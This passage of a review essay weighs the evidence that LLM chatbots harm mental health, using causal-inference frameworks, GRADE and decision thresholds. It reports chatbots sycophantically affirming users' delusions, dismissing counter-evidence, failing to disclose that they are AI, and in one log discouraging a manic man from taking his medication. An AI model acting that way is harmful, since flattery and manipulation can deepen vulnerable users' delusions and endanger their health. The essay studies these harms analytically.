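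It is hard to establish that chatbot use came before the harm, particularly for psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often search the internet about what they are experiencing. If they now ask a chatbot instead, their chatbot use will come before the diagnosis but after the illness began.

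### Objections to strength, specificity and plausibility

Hill put strength first, but the strength of an association depends partly on how common the harm is for other reasons. Suppose chatbots make two extra people in every hundred ill. If the illness is depression, and 20 percent would have had it anyway, the rate rises to 22 percent and the risk ratio is 1.1. If it is a delusional illness that only 0.1 percent would have had anyway, the rate rises to 2.1 percent and the ratio is 21, although the number of extra cases is the same. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, add that confounding can produce strong associations too. For example, people who use an app for the bereaved would be unusually sad even before the app could affect them.

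Specificity, the idea that one cause should have one effect, has fared worse. Hill himself warned against relying on it, noting that milk can spread diphtheria, typhoid, scarlet fever and several other diseases. Before anyone knew about bacteria, an investigator who insisted on specificity would have wrongly ruled out milk as the cause. Hugh-Jones, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Does regular engagement with arts and creative activities improve adolescent mental health*, dropped specificity from their assessment because so many things affect mental health. Shimonovich and colleagues prefer negative controls, which keep the useful part of specificity, that a real cause should leave some outcomes unchanged. For chatbots, depression scores from before ChatGPT existed could serve as a negative control.

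Plausibility depends on what people already know or believe. Hill quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd that a ship's passenger could catch typhus from vermin, which is how typhus spreads. Today the greater danger is that plausible stories are too easy to find. A chatbot available at three in the morning might comfort a lonely person or keep her from sleeping, and it might help her rehearse a conversation with a friend or replace the friend. Since both harm and benefit are plausible, plausibility helps little in choosing between them.

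### Could one bias explain every result?

Agreement between studies is weak evidence if they all used similar methods, because they may share the same bias. Hill borrowed an example in which researchers ask patients awaiting surgery for a stomach ulcer about recent crises at home, and compare them with patients awaiting a hernia operation. A man whose wife has just left him can put off the hernia operation, but not surgery for a perforated ulcer. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises don't cause ulcers, and repeating the study the same way would not remove this bias.

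Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, propose triangulation, which means combining methods whose main biases are unrelated. The methods must address the same causal question, and researchers must allow for differences in when and for how long people were exposed. Researchers should also state each method's main biases and, where possible, their direction. Ideally, some of the methods should have opposite biases. Running several statistical analyses on the same data doesn't count as triangulation. For example, ten analyses of the January survey would all lack a measure of loneliness.

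The table applies this approach to whether using chatbots worsens people's mental health.

| Kind of evidence | Main sources of bias | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports, such as the Aarhus notes | Staff and families record bad outcomes more often than ordinary use | Towards harm |
| One-off surveys | Distressed people turn to chatbots | Towards harm, though users' higher incomes push the other way |
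| Repeated surveys and the emulated trial | Life events between surveys; harm that began before the first survey; dropout | Either way |
| Reddit posts before and after people take up a companion app | People start at a bad time in their lives | Towards harm |
| Randomised trials | Short exposure, mostly healthy volunteers, and chatbot use outside the trial | Towards no effect |

Distress that came before chatbot use could explain most of the apparent harm in the surveys and the Reddit posts, and some of it in the case reports. It can't explain why randomly assigned chatbots changed people's attachment or their views of a quarrel, but those outcomes aren't measures of mental health. For mental health, the methods biased towards finding harm mostly find it, while the trials, which are biased towards finding no effect, mostly find little. We would expect roughly this pattern if chatbots had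 no average effect, but also if they did modest harm that builds up slowly.

Results that go against a method's bias are more informative than results that agree with it. The survey of Chinese students should have been biased towards finding harm, yet it found no association between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms. Diel and colleagues also describe a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. Both results are modest evidence against a large effect of ordinary use.

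The difference in duration is harder to deal with, as Lawlor and colleagues show using studies of blood pressure and heart disease. Drug trials lowered people's blood pressure for an average of 4.6 years, cohort studies followed people for 13.2 years, and genetic studies compared people whose inherited variants had lowered their blood pressure all their lives, or for about 55 years. The longer people's blood pressure had been lower, the more they were protected against heart disease. The main biases in the trials and cohort studies should have exaggerated the protection, so they couldn't explain this order, but duration could.

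Chatbot studies show a similar pattern. Trials lasting weeks find little effect on health, while surveys of people who may have used chatbots for years find larger associations. But selection, the main bias in the surveys, would also produce this pattern, because distressed people choose to use chatbots in ordinary life and can't choose their group in a trial. We therefore can't distinguish slow harm from selection by comparing trials with surveys.

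A study biased towards finding a benefit would help test whether chatbots cause harm. Suppose a company gives its best-paid staff a chatbot a year before everyone else. Those staff probably had better mental health to begin with, so confounding would be an unlikely explanation if their mental health got worse. Comparing siblings who differ in chatbot use would remove much of the influence of family background, but not the influence of events that affect only one sibling, such as a break-up. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing such a combination of methods in advance, because otherwise a researcher can pick studies afterwards that happen to agree.

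### Two official ways of grading evidence

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate certainty in an estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and observational evidence at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, unexplained disagreement between studies, imprecision, publication bias or indirectness, such as the use of surrogate outcomes. They can raise it for a large effect or a dose-response gradient, or if the remaining confounding would probably have made the effect look smaller.

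Observational evidence can be rated high even without trials. The evidence on smoking and lung cancer would start at low and rise two levels to high because the effect is very large. The January survey would also start at low, but its risk ratio of 1.2 is too small to raise its rating. It would probably drop to very low because it can't establish whether use or depression came first.

These rules have weaknesses that matter for chatbots. Shimonovich and colleagues point out that GRADE gives a natural experiment the same starting level as any other observational study, and that it raises the rating of evidence that shows a dose-response gradient, even though loneliness alone could create one.

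A ranking of evidence designed for treatments can also set an impossible standard for harms. *Applying the Bradford Hill Criteria for Causation to Repetitive Head Impacts* criticises an expert group on concussion that did not recognise repeated head impacts as a cause of a degenerative brain disease. The group used a ranking developed for clinical decisions, but no randomised trial will ever assign people to years of head impacts.

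The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, sorts substances and activities into those that cause cancer in humans (Group 1), those that probably do (2A), those that possibly do (2B), and those it can't classify (3). These categories describe hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at all, not how much cancer it causes. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1, though smoking is far more dangerous.

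For chatbots, the hazard question is whether a conversation can worsen anyone's delusion. A detailed log of a chatbot discouraging a manic man from taking his medication, followed by his refusal to take it, is fairly good evidence that such conversations can contribute to harm. But it is almost no evidence of how many users come to harm, which is the kind of estimate that GRADE assesses. People who think the danger is proven may be asking whether harm can happen, while people who think the evidence is poor may be asking how often it does.

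### How a chatbot might amplify a delusion

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a chatbot could worsen a delusion. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. A user who suspects his colleagues of plotting may therefore get a sympathetic answer that treats the plot as real. He becomes more certain and says so, and because the model bases its next reply partly on what he has said, that reply is likely to agree even more. Someone who has withdrawn from friends has fewer people to interrupt this loop, and people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

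A small calculation shows why the strength of the loop matters. Suppose an initial suspicion has a strength of 1, and each exchange adds a fraction *g* of what the previous exchange added. If *g* is below 1, the suspicion eventually reaches

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *g*).

With *g* at 0.5 it doubles, and with *g* at 0.9 it grows tenfold. At 1 or more it keeps growing throughout the conversation. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) develops a more elaborate model, in which a user's opinion can switch between two interpretations, one of them delusional, and sycophantic feedback strengthens the user's initial view beyond a critical threshold. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, telling simulated users about sycophancy made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it. Making the chatbot stick to facts did not eliminate it either,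 because a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which true things to mention.

Nobody has measured *g* in people. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user, whose level of paranoia varied between conversations, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six manners, some of which reinforced paranoia, so they had partly built in its effect. The user was a language model imitating a paranoid person, and it had no chance to sleep or talk to anyone else between turns.

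Real chat logs provide better evidence of what the chatbot says. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the analysis of 19 users' conversations mentioned earlier, found that 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. In a typical pattern, the chatbot rephrased an idea, extended it and then told the user how important it was. Chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's belief.

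The first step of the mechanism, in which the model agrees with a deluded user, is well established, at least for older models. The best evidence for the second step, in which agreement makes the user more certain, comes from experiments about ordinary quarrels. There is hardly any evidence for the third, in which greater certainty becomes a lasting delusion that the person would not otherwise have had.

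A mechanism whose first step is well supported justifies looking for the harm and testing models for sycophancy, but it shouldn't replace evidence that the harm occurs. Heart doctors had a good explanation of why certain drugs should help their patients, but the drugs turned out to kill patients. Most of the researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed wrongly predicted which way a chatbot would push people. A harm that shows up clearly in people also shouldn't be dismissed because its mechanism isn't fully known. The 1964 committee correctly concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, even though the animal experiments had failed.

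### What cannabis research can and can't teach

Cannabis and psychosis make a useful comparison because researchers can't ethically give teenagers cannabis for years to see who develops schizophrenia. *Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?* (Pourebrahim, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies and found an odds ratio of 2.88 (95 percent confidence interval 2.24 to 3.70). If we treat that as a risk ratio, its E-value is about 5.2, compared with 1.7 for the January survey of AI use, so a confounder would have to be much stronger to fully explain the cannabis result than to explain the survey result.

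The main rival theory is shared vulnerability, in which the same traits or genes lead people both to use cannabis and to develop schizophrenia. The equivalent theory for chatbots is that loneliness explains the harms attributed to them. Pourebrahim and colleagues argue that the few genes cannabis use and schizophrenia appear to have in common are a coincidence, because hundreds of genes contribute to each. This conclusion is premature, since many small genetic effects could add up to a considerable shared risk.

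Their pooled figure also calls for caution. They combined one-off surveys with studies that followed teenagers for years, and they counted how many of Hill's nine viewpoints supported causation, finding five. The most striking results, odds ratios of 26.7 and 6.5, came from two studies of adolescents. But the first fell to 11.2 when it included all psychotic episodes, not only those that led to hospital care.

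Experiments do provide one part of the cannabis case. Even low doses of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, can produce brief psychotic symptoms in volunteers. The sycophancy experiments likewise show a short-term effect of chatbots without showing that it turns into a lasting illness. But the two cases are less alike than they look, because THC produces a milder form of the harm in question, while a flattering chatbot makes people surer that they were right in a quarrel, which is very different from psychosis.

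Cannabis researchers also have an estimate of how much more common psychosis is among users than among similar non-users, though they still disagree about how much of the difference cannabis causes. Researchers studying chatbots and psychosis have no such estimate, so they have barely begun to argue about confounding.

### Where the studies are missing

Diel and colleagues' review shows how uneven the research is. They screened 3,137 articles and kept 119 on possible harms to mental health. Of these, 32 were general discussions without new data. Another 36 dealt with emotional dependence, 29 with people seeking mental health support from chatbots, 15 with relying on chatbots for thinking, and only seven with psychosis. Six of those seven were conceptual, and the other tested chatbots on scripted conversations.

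Of the 29 papers on mental health support, 18 tested chatbots' replies to invented cases or standard questions, and two examined conversations between chatbots and patients. The tests show that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies, but not whether users act on them. Diel and colleagues found no research on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms. The later sycophancy experiments measured judgement, trust and satisfaction rather than symptoms.

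Many more studies examine dependence, but 19 of the 36 were correlational surveys taken at a single point in time. One study in the review classed 76 percent of 1,000 users as mildly to moderately dependent. A figure that high may reflect the questionnaire's design more than users' actual dependence. Diel and colleagues note that nobody has checked such scales against clinical assessments.

They found the strongest evidence for a different kind of harm, in which people who hand a mental task to a chatbot do worse on later tasks. This is probably in part because that harm is easy to study. Researchers can randomly assign students to write an essay with or without a chatbot and test them the same afternoon. They can't run a similar experiment on self-harm, so the amount of evidence for each harm partly reflects how easy it is to study.

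The review is limited because its searches ended in November 2025, it left out studies that focused on benefits, and it did not assess the quality of the papers. It also states that it identified no randomised trials, although it describes the MIT and OpenAI trial.

### Grading four claims

The table uses GRADE's four levels, but the grades are judgements and not the result of a formal GRADE review.

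| Claim | Certainty | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies change people's judgement and trust | High, for the minutes after a conversation and compared with a critical chatbot | Experiments randomly assigned thousands of people and found consistent effects. Certainty is only moderate compared with a neutral chatbot, because one experiment found no difference in how much people blamed the other person. |
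| Relationship-seeking design increases attachment | Moderate | In a large randomised trial, people were sadder to part from the relationship-seeking models. But the trial used one model for four weeks, the most intense version produced less attachment than a milder one, and sadness at parting is a surrogate for dependence. |
| Frequent ordinary use causes depression | Very low | The associations are small and loneliness could explain them. The emulated trial found no clear effect, and distress predicts later use more reliably than use predicts later distress. |
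| Chatbot use raises the risk of self-harm | Very low | The evidence consists mainly of case reports, lawsuits and tests of chatbots' replies. It includes no comparison of self-harm rates among similar users and non-users. |

The last two claims have the same grade for different reasons. Research on depression makes a large average effect in adults over a few months unlikely. Researchers have no estimate of the effect on self-harm, so a large increase, a small increase and a decrease are all still possible.

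It would also be a mistake to use the first two claims to support the fourth by arguing that sycophancy builds trust, trust becomes attachment, and attached users are more likely to harm themselves. Attachment could make self-harm more or less likely. A teenager who trusts a chatbot may believe it when it agrees that her situation is hopeless. But she may also tell it about suicidal thoughts she has hidden from everyone else, and call a crisis line because it asked her to.

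## How sure must a decision-maker be before acting?

It is very uncertain whether chatbots raise the risk of self-harm, but a company can't decide whether to add a break reminder, or a government whether to ban companion apps, from that uncertainty alone. At the end of his 1965 lecture, Hill argued that scientists should judge the evidence without considering the decisions that depend on it, but that people who have to act need "differential standards before we convict". On slight evidence, he would restrict a drug for morning sickness, since he saw no great harm in being wrong. On fair evidence, he would have a workplace replace an oil that probably causes cancer with one that doesn't. He wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people burn a fuel they dislike at home, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoy.

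Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that epidemiologists constantly cite Hill's nine viewpoints but hardly ever cite this passage. They read it as an early argument for weighing benefits against drawbacks, and add that keeping the status quo is also a decision. But they fault the morning-sickness example because Hill assumed that the women would lose little without the drug. People who don't use a product easily underrate what its users get from it, and a regulator who has never confided in a chatbot could make the same mistake.

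### The action threshold

A simple rule captures Hill's reasoning. Let p be the probability that the harm is causal, B the harm that a measure would avert if it is, and C the cost of the measure, which people bear whether or not the harm is causal. B and C must be in the same units, such as years of healthy life. On average the measure averts p × B, so it does more good than harm if

p > C ÷ B.

A measure is justified if the probability that chatbots cause the harm is higher than the measure's action threshold, which is its cost divided by the harm it would avert if they do. A break reminder that would avert 50 units of harm and cost 1 has a threshold of 2 percent, while a ban that would avert 100 and cost 60 has a threshold of 60 percent. Someone who puts the probability between 10 and 50 percent should therefore support the reminder and oppose the ban, and needn't settle on an exact figure.

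This rule does not depend on statistical significance. Phillips and Goodman would let a regulator ban an easily replaced chemical based on an honest estimate that it has a 50% chance of being hazardous. They point out that researchers would then gain less by manipulating their data to get a result just above or just below the significance threshold.

The rule is easy to misapply. A GRADE rating of very low certainty means that the true effect may be far from the estimate in either direction, so it doesn't imply that p is low. B depends on both how bad the harm is and how well the measure works. The warning labels about sycophancy cost almost nothing, but they barely changed how right people felt they were, so their B may be close to zero and their threshold could be high. If chatbots help some users, C should include the help those users lose when a measure takes the chatbots away.

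### Act now, or wait for the study?

A decision-maker can often learn more before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, a 1980 paper on medical testing, describes when doctors should do so. A doctor should withhold treatment if a disease is improbable enough, treat without further tests if it is probable enough, and test first if the probability is in between.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that companion apps cause some harm, a one-year study will settle the question, and the decision matters for five years. A strong measure, such as closing the apps, would avert 100 units of harm a year if the apps cause the harm, but would have drawbacks equal to 60 units a year whether or not they do. A mild measure, such as making the apps less flattering by default, would avert 30 units a year and have drawbacks equal to 5.

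| | Strong measure | Mild measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 5 ÷ 30 = 17% |
| Act for good | 5 × (0.3 × 100 − 60) = −150 | 5 × (0.3 × 30 − 5) = 20 |
| Wait for the study, then act if the harm is causal | 0.3 × 4 × (100 − 60) = 48 | 0.3 × 4 × (30 − 5) = 30 |
| Act now, then stop if the harm is not causal | (0.3 × 100 − 60) + 48 = 18 | (0.3 × 30 − 5) + 30 = 34 |

The best choice is to start the mild measure now and hold off on the strong one. Acting now differs from waiting only in the first year, when the strong measure loses 30 units on average and the mild one gains 4. The mild measure is worth having even if nobody ever revisits it, but being able to stop it adds another 14 units because there is a 70 percent chance that it is pointless.

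If the study cost 10 units, it would be worth running before or alongside the strong measure for any p between about 6 and 96 percent. Few people who have read the research on chatbots could honestly put p outside that range.

### When the measure spoils the study

This result assumes that the study can go ahead while the mild measure is in force. If the company changes the default for everyone on the same day, researchers may have no comparison group. In that case, the option in the last row of the table is no longer available. That leaves acting permanently, worth 20 units, and waiting, worth 30, so waiting is better even though the 30 percent probability is well above the 17 percent threshold.

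The company could avoid this by giving the new default to a random half of users for the first year. That would yield 32 units: 2 from the half who get it and 30 from what the company learns from the study. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar option for new medical treatments, called "only in research", in which patients can get a treatment only as part of a study. This can be the right choice even for a treatment that looks worthwhile on present evidence, if approving it for everyone would make the research impossible.

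Claxton and colleagues also warn about costs that a decision-maker can't recover after reversing a decision. Suppose the mild measure needed an age-checking system that cost 10 units to build. Acting now would then be worth 24. Waiting would be worth 27, because the company would build the system only if the study found harm. Changing a model's instructions costs much less to undo than building an age-checking system, so a company can do it on weaker evidence.

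A single study is unlikely to settle the question. If the study gave the right answer only four times in five, waiting before taking the strong measure would be worth about 5 units instead of 48, mainly because a false alarm could lead to four years of needless closure. For the mild measure, the best option would still be to start now and revise it later, which would be worth about 25 units. A weak study is therefore much more useful for deciding on mild measures than on strong ones.

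There is also less to gain from studying a product first if it will soon change, and chatbots change so fast that the findings may not stay useful for five years. If the findings were useful for only two years and the mild measure spoiled the study, acting permanently would be worth 8 units and waiting would be worth 7.5.

### What users would lose

The best evidence that chatbots help people comes from trials of programs built to deliver therapy. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) examined 14 reviews of such research. One review pooled 32 studies with 6,089 participants and found that chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.29 standard deviations in the short term (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.38). The average chatbot user therefore had milder symptoms than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The review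 found no significant long-term effect.

A review of trials with young people found a larger effect on depression, 0.61, but no clear effect on anxiety, stress or well-being. In 12 of its 15 trials the chatbot chose from prepared replies, so these results apply only loosely to ChatGPT or Character.AI. Another review covered 44,773 people, of whom only 127 were in control groups. Tieu and colleagues conclude that chatbots are promising but unproven as a treatment. A regulator who requires a comparison group before accepting that chatbots cause harm should also require one before accepting that they help.

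Even a modest benefit from a chatbot could matter to someone with no alternative. In *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, a BMJ news analysis from October 2025, Stokel-Walker reports that demand for mental health services in Britain has risen by 21 percent since 2016. Laura Vowels, a psychologist who has tested a relationship-support chatbot, told him that two years on a waiting list is a very long time for a 12-year-old. She expects that if governments banned chatbots from giving mental health support, companies would relabel them as "wellness" products and no clinician would oversee them. Roman Raczka, president of the British Psychological Society, would rather see more spending on staff, with chatbots only supplementing their care. Both could be right, but a ban could take effect next month, years before new staff could be trained.

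Studies of platform changes suggest that taking a chatbot away can also distress people who are attached to it. Some of them will turn to something else, possibly something worse. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much chatbots differ in ways that might matter to people who switch. They wrote a design code against behaviour such as flattering users, claiming to have a body or feelings, offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company, and using hooks to prolong a conversation. They gave 26 models 969 opening messages, 322 from real ChatGPT conversations and the rest rewritten from real messages. Another model judged the replies on 3,147 points.

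Grok-4.7 broke the code on 13.8 percent of these points and GPT-6 Astra on 19.2 percent, while the openly available DeepSeek and Qwen models broke it on around 60 percent. If a rule drove people away from GPT-6 Astra, and a third of them moved to a model at 60 percent and talked to it just as much, that third would see about as many violations as the whole group had before, even if everyone else gave up chatbots. This comparison is only a rough guide because violations are not injuries, but it shows how little migration could cancel a measure's benefit. A regulator would also find it hard to withdraw a model that people can download and run themselves.

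Losses of privacy and free expression are harder to measure on the same scale as depression, but a decision-maker who leaves them out for that reason in effect values them at zero. To keep out 17-year-olds, a company has to check the ages of adults too, including those who came to discuss an abusive partner or an illness they have told nobody about. To detect a crisis, it has to scan private conversations. A rule against romantic role-play would stop adults from writing a kind of fiction that many of them enjoy, and Huang and colleagues' code lets an informed adult ask for role-play for reasons like enjoyment.

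### What waiting costs

Waiting for a study also risks harm, because people keep using the product. In the example, a year without the strong measure means 30 units of harm on average, and 100 if the apps cause the harm. Some of that harm may be permanent, such as a child's death, whereas a company can restore a companion app that it wrongly removed.

The number of people exposed is large and growing. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) cites a survey in which 52 percent of American adults had used a chatbot. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that the share of young people who use chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five in one year. This growth makes any mistake more serious, but it doesn't change the threshold for acting much, because more users mean both more harm to avert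 and more people to inconvenience.

Waiting for a study may also make strong measures harder on users later. People who have talked to a companion app for three years will probably take its removal harder than people who installed it last week. A regulator who suspects that the app may eventually have to be closed could limit this distress by restricting new sign-ups during the study, or by applying a new default only to new accounts.

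Above all, waiting is worth something only if somebody is doing the study. Without a study, waiting is worth nothing in either column of the table, while the mild measure is worth 20 units. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for better evidence to delay regulation, and argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. That history is a good reason to ask anyone who calls for more research who will pay for it and when it will finish, though it doesn't show that chatbots are as dangerous as cigarettes.

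### Better safe than sorry?

Many environmental laws and treaties deal with uncertainty through the precautionary principle, versions of which vary widely in strength. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

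Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. For example, banning companion apps could leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to, while allowing them could leave her with a chatbot that agrees her life is hopeless. A government that may not take any step that could do serious harm can therefore neither ban the apps nor allow them.

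Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, dwell on cases that come easily to mind, and neglect the side effects of regulation. People are likely to make these mistakes with chatbots, because any deaths chatbots prevent rarely make the news.

Sunstein's objection is convincing against the Wingspread version but weak against the Rio version, which already limits itself to cost-effective measures. He accepts that spending a lot to prevent a small chance of disaster can be sensible, so his objection is not an argument for inaction. The threshold rule gives the same result, because C ÷ B is very small when B is very large.

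The European Union's approach is closer to the rule than to Wingspread. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, authorities must first identify a possible danger, evaluate the data and establish how uncertain the data are. They must then keep any measure proportionate, base it on the drawbacks of both acting and not acting, and leave it open to review as the science develops. The last condition matters most for chatbots, because it lets authorities act without committing to a permanent measure.

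Phillips and Goodman criticise precautionary principles for replacing one default with its opposite. Instead of allowing everything until someone proves harm, a regulator restricts everything until someone proves safety, and in both cases the default determines the policy when evidence is lacking. American advice on social media shows how much a default can matter. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compares several official reports. The Surgeon General's office found too little evidence that social media was safe enough for children, and recommended limiting their access. The National Academies found that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, and cautioned against broad restrictions. These findings could both be true. The reports had very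 few sources in common, so the default may not explain the whole disagreement. Neither finding gives the size of p or of the losses a restriction would cause.

### A recall after a few deaths

Huang and colleagues offer a different argument for acting early. They acknowledge that the known cases in which young chatbot users died by suicide or had inappropriate sexual relationships with chatbots are too few to establish the risk statistically. But companies commonly recall other consumer products after only a few deaths linked to their design, and Huang and colleagues think chatbots call for the same caution. They disclose that they developed their code with attorneys involved in some of these cases, and they note that the lawsuits contain allegations, not court findings.

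The comparison is weaker evidence of cause than it looks. If a baby's head gets stuck between the bars of a cot, investigators can see how the cot killed the baby, and babies in well-made cots don't die that way. Suicide has many causes, and tens of thousands of ChatGPT's weekly users would be expected to die by suicide each year even if it were harmless, so a few deaths among them are weaker evidence than a few deaths in a faulty cot. A chat log in which the chatbot encourages a suicidal user is much closer to the cot evidence, because it shows a fault in the design even when nobody can say whether the user would otherwise have lived.

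The argument is stronger on cost. A recall usually means a repair, a replacement or a refund, and parents can buy another cot, so C is low and slight evidence is enough. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a repair is to change the behaviour in question, as OpenAI did when it rolled back its overly agreeable GPT-4o update within days. Closing every companion app would be more like banning all cots, so C would be higher and the evidence would need to be stronger.

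Huang and colleagues' results suggest that such repairs are feasible. Over 19 months, the share of checks that Grok models violated fell from 67.3 percent to 13.8 percent. The opening messages had been public since May 2026, so a company could have trained its later models to pass the test. But Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also did best on 229 longer conversations that the researchers had kept private. Progress is uneven, though. In 53.1 percent of the relevant checks, even Grok-4.7 failed to disclose that it was an AI when users showed signs of treating it as a real person.

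We don't know how much harm these repairs would prevent. Huang and colleagues don't claim that a single violation hurts anyone, and their score gives the same weight to a chatbot saying "we" when talking about humans as to one offering to replace a lonely user's friends. The second seems much more likely to matter. A few well-documented cases are a good reason to fix a dangerous behaviour quickly, even without a trial, but they don't justify withdrawing a product that many people find useful.

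### Who should produce the evidence?

In most markets, someone who thinks a product is dangerous has to show that it is. EUR-Lex lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions in the European Union, and says that authorities acting on the precautionary principle may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, case by case. Showing that a chatbot is dangerous is harder for outsiders, because the companies hold the usage records and the conversations, and only they can easily randomise a feature. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) adds that most safety measures in these products are proprietary, and that companies publish little or nothing about how well they work.

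According to the University of Cambridge, a 2025 paper in *Science* by Amy Orben and Nathan Matias, who study the effects of digital technology, describes a cycle in which companies leave safety research to outside scientists who lack data and money. Good causal evidence then arrives too late to support regulation, and without the threat of regulation, companies have little reason to fund research.

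Requiring companies to prove that their chatbots are safe would end the cycle, but it would be too strict because it would amount to a ban. A trial would need 12 million people in each arm to detect even a 10 percent rise in suicide risk, so no company could prove that its product causes no such rise.

A duty to produce evidence is much more reasonable than a duty to prove safety. The European Commission's 2000 approach to precaution allowed for measures that make someone responsible for supplying the science a risk assessment needs. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, this could mean running a depression trial with 13,000 volunteers and publishing the result. A start-up with 20,000 users couldn't do that, but it could contribute data to a joint study.

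If a company refuses, its silence is itself weak evidence. Suppose companies publish reassuring results 40 percent of the time when their product is safe and 10 percent of the time when it is harmful. If p was 30 percent beforehand, hearing nothing raises it to

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39 percent.

This would be enough to justify a measure with a threshold of 35 percent, but not the strong measure in the example. The inference fails if the company has an innocent reason for keeping quiet, such as a privacy law that prevents it from sharing conversations.

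Orben and Matias also propose requiring less evidence before researchers test possible remedies on the products of companies that obstruct independent research and hide their own safety tests. Panels of experts, members of the public or people affected by the technology could decide how much evidence is enough. Such panels make sense because B and C depend partly on how people value safety, companionship and privacy, and epidemiologists have no special authority on those values.

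When a company withholds its records, requiring less evidence to justify a test is a sensible incentive to disclose them, since a test can be small and brief. That lower standard would be a mistake for bans. A fine or an order to open the records falls on the company, but closing the app also punishes its users, who had no say in what the company published.

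## What happened when regulators acted early or late?

Dividing a measure's cost by the harm it would prevent shows how sure a regulator needs to be before acting. This is easy with invented numbers, but regulators of real products usually learned both numbers years later, and sometimes found that they had overlooked one of them.

### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that swells the brain and damages the liver, usually in a child recovering from flu or chickenpox. Reported cases in the United States peaked at 555 in 1980, according to *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999). Of the patients in the years the paper studied, 31 percent died.

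That November, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) published two case-control studies, which compared children who had the syndrome with similar children who had recovered normally from the same kind of infection. In Ohio, 95 of 98 patients had taken aspirin or a related drug, compared with 114 of 160 other children. After adjusting for fever, headache and sore throat, researchers estimated that the drugs multiplied the risk by 11.3 (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 47.5). In Michigan, all 14 patients had taken the drugs, compared with 14 of 21 other children with equally high fevers.

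CDC's *Reye Syndrome* (1980) acknowledged that parents whose child had nearly died might remember medicines better, and that sicker children might get more medicine. But only 16 percent of the Ohio patients had taken paracetamol, compared with 32 percent of the other children. If better recall explained the link with aspirin, the patients' parents should have reported more paracetamol too. Paracetamol was therefore a negative control, though an imperfect one, since parents tend to give either aspirin or paracetamol.

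The CDC advised parents to be cautious with aspirin. By June 1982 there was a fourth study, and CDC's *Surgeon General's Advisory on the Use of Salicylates and Reye Syndrome* called the evidence strong enough to justify a warning. The health secretary, Richard Schweiker, said that month that he would require warning labels on aspirin, but he changed his mind in November. The Los Angeles Times' *Aspirin-Reye's Chronology* (1987) reports that the aspirin makers' trade group had meanwhile complained to the White House budget office, where an official told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had not made its case. The executive committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics also had doubts and wanted more research first.

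In October 1983, after another meeting with the trade group, officials warehoused 470,000 warning pamphlets meant for supermarkets. In the replacement pamphlet, the answer to whether parents should avoid giving aspirin to children with flu symptoms began "Not necessarily". Warning labels became mandatory only in 1986, after a government pilot study had found an odds ratio of 16.1 for the association between aspirin and Reye's syndrome.

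Parents could switch to paracetamol, which was just as cheap and easy to find, so a warning needed very little evidence to justify it. Even if there had been only a 10 percent chance that aspirin was to blame, a warning that ended its use in sick children would have prevented about 17 expected deaths in a year like 1980. The industry's allies said a warning could also do harm, including by causing panic and overdoses of other medicines. Those risks were worth monitoring, but they would have had to be large to outweigh the deaths prevented.

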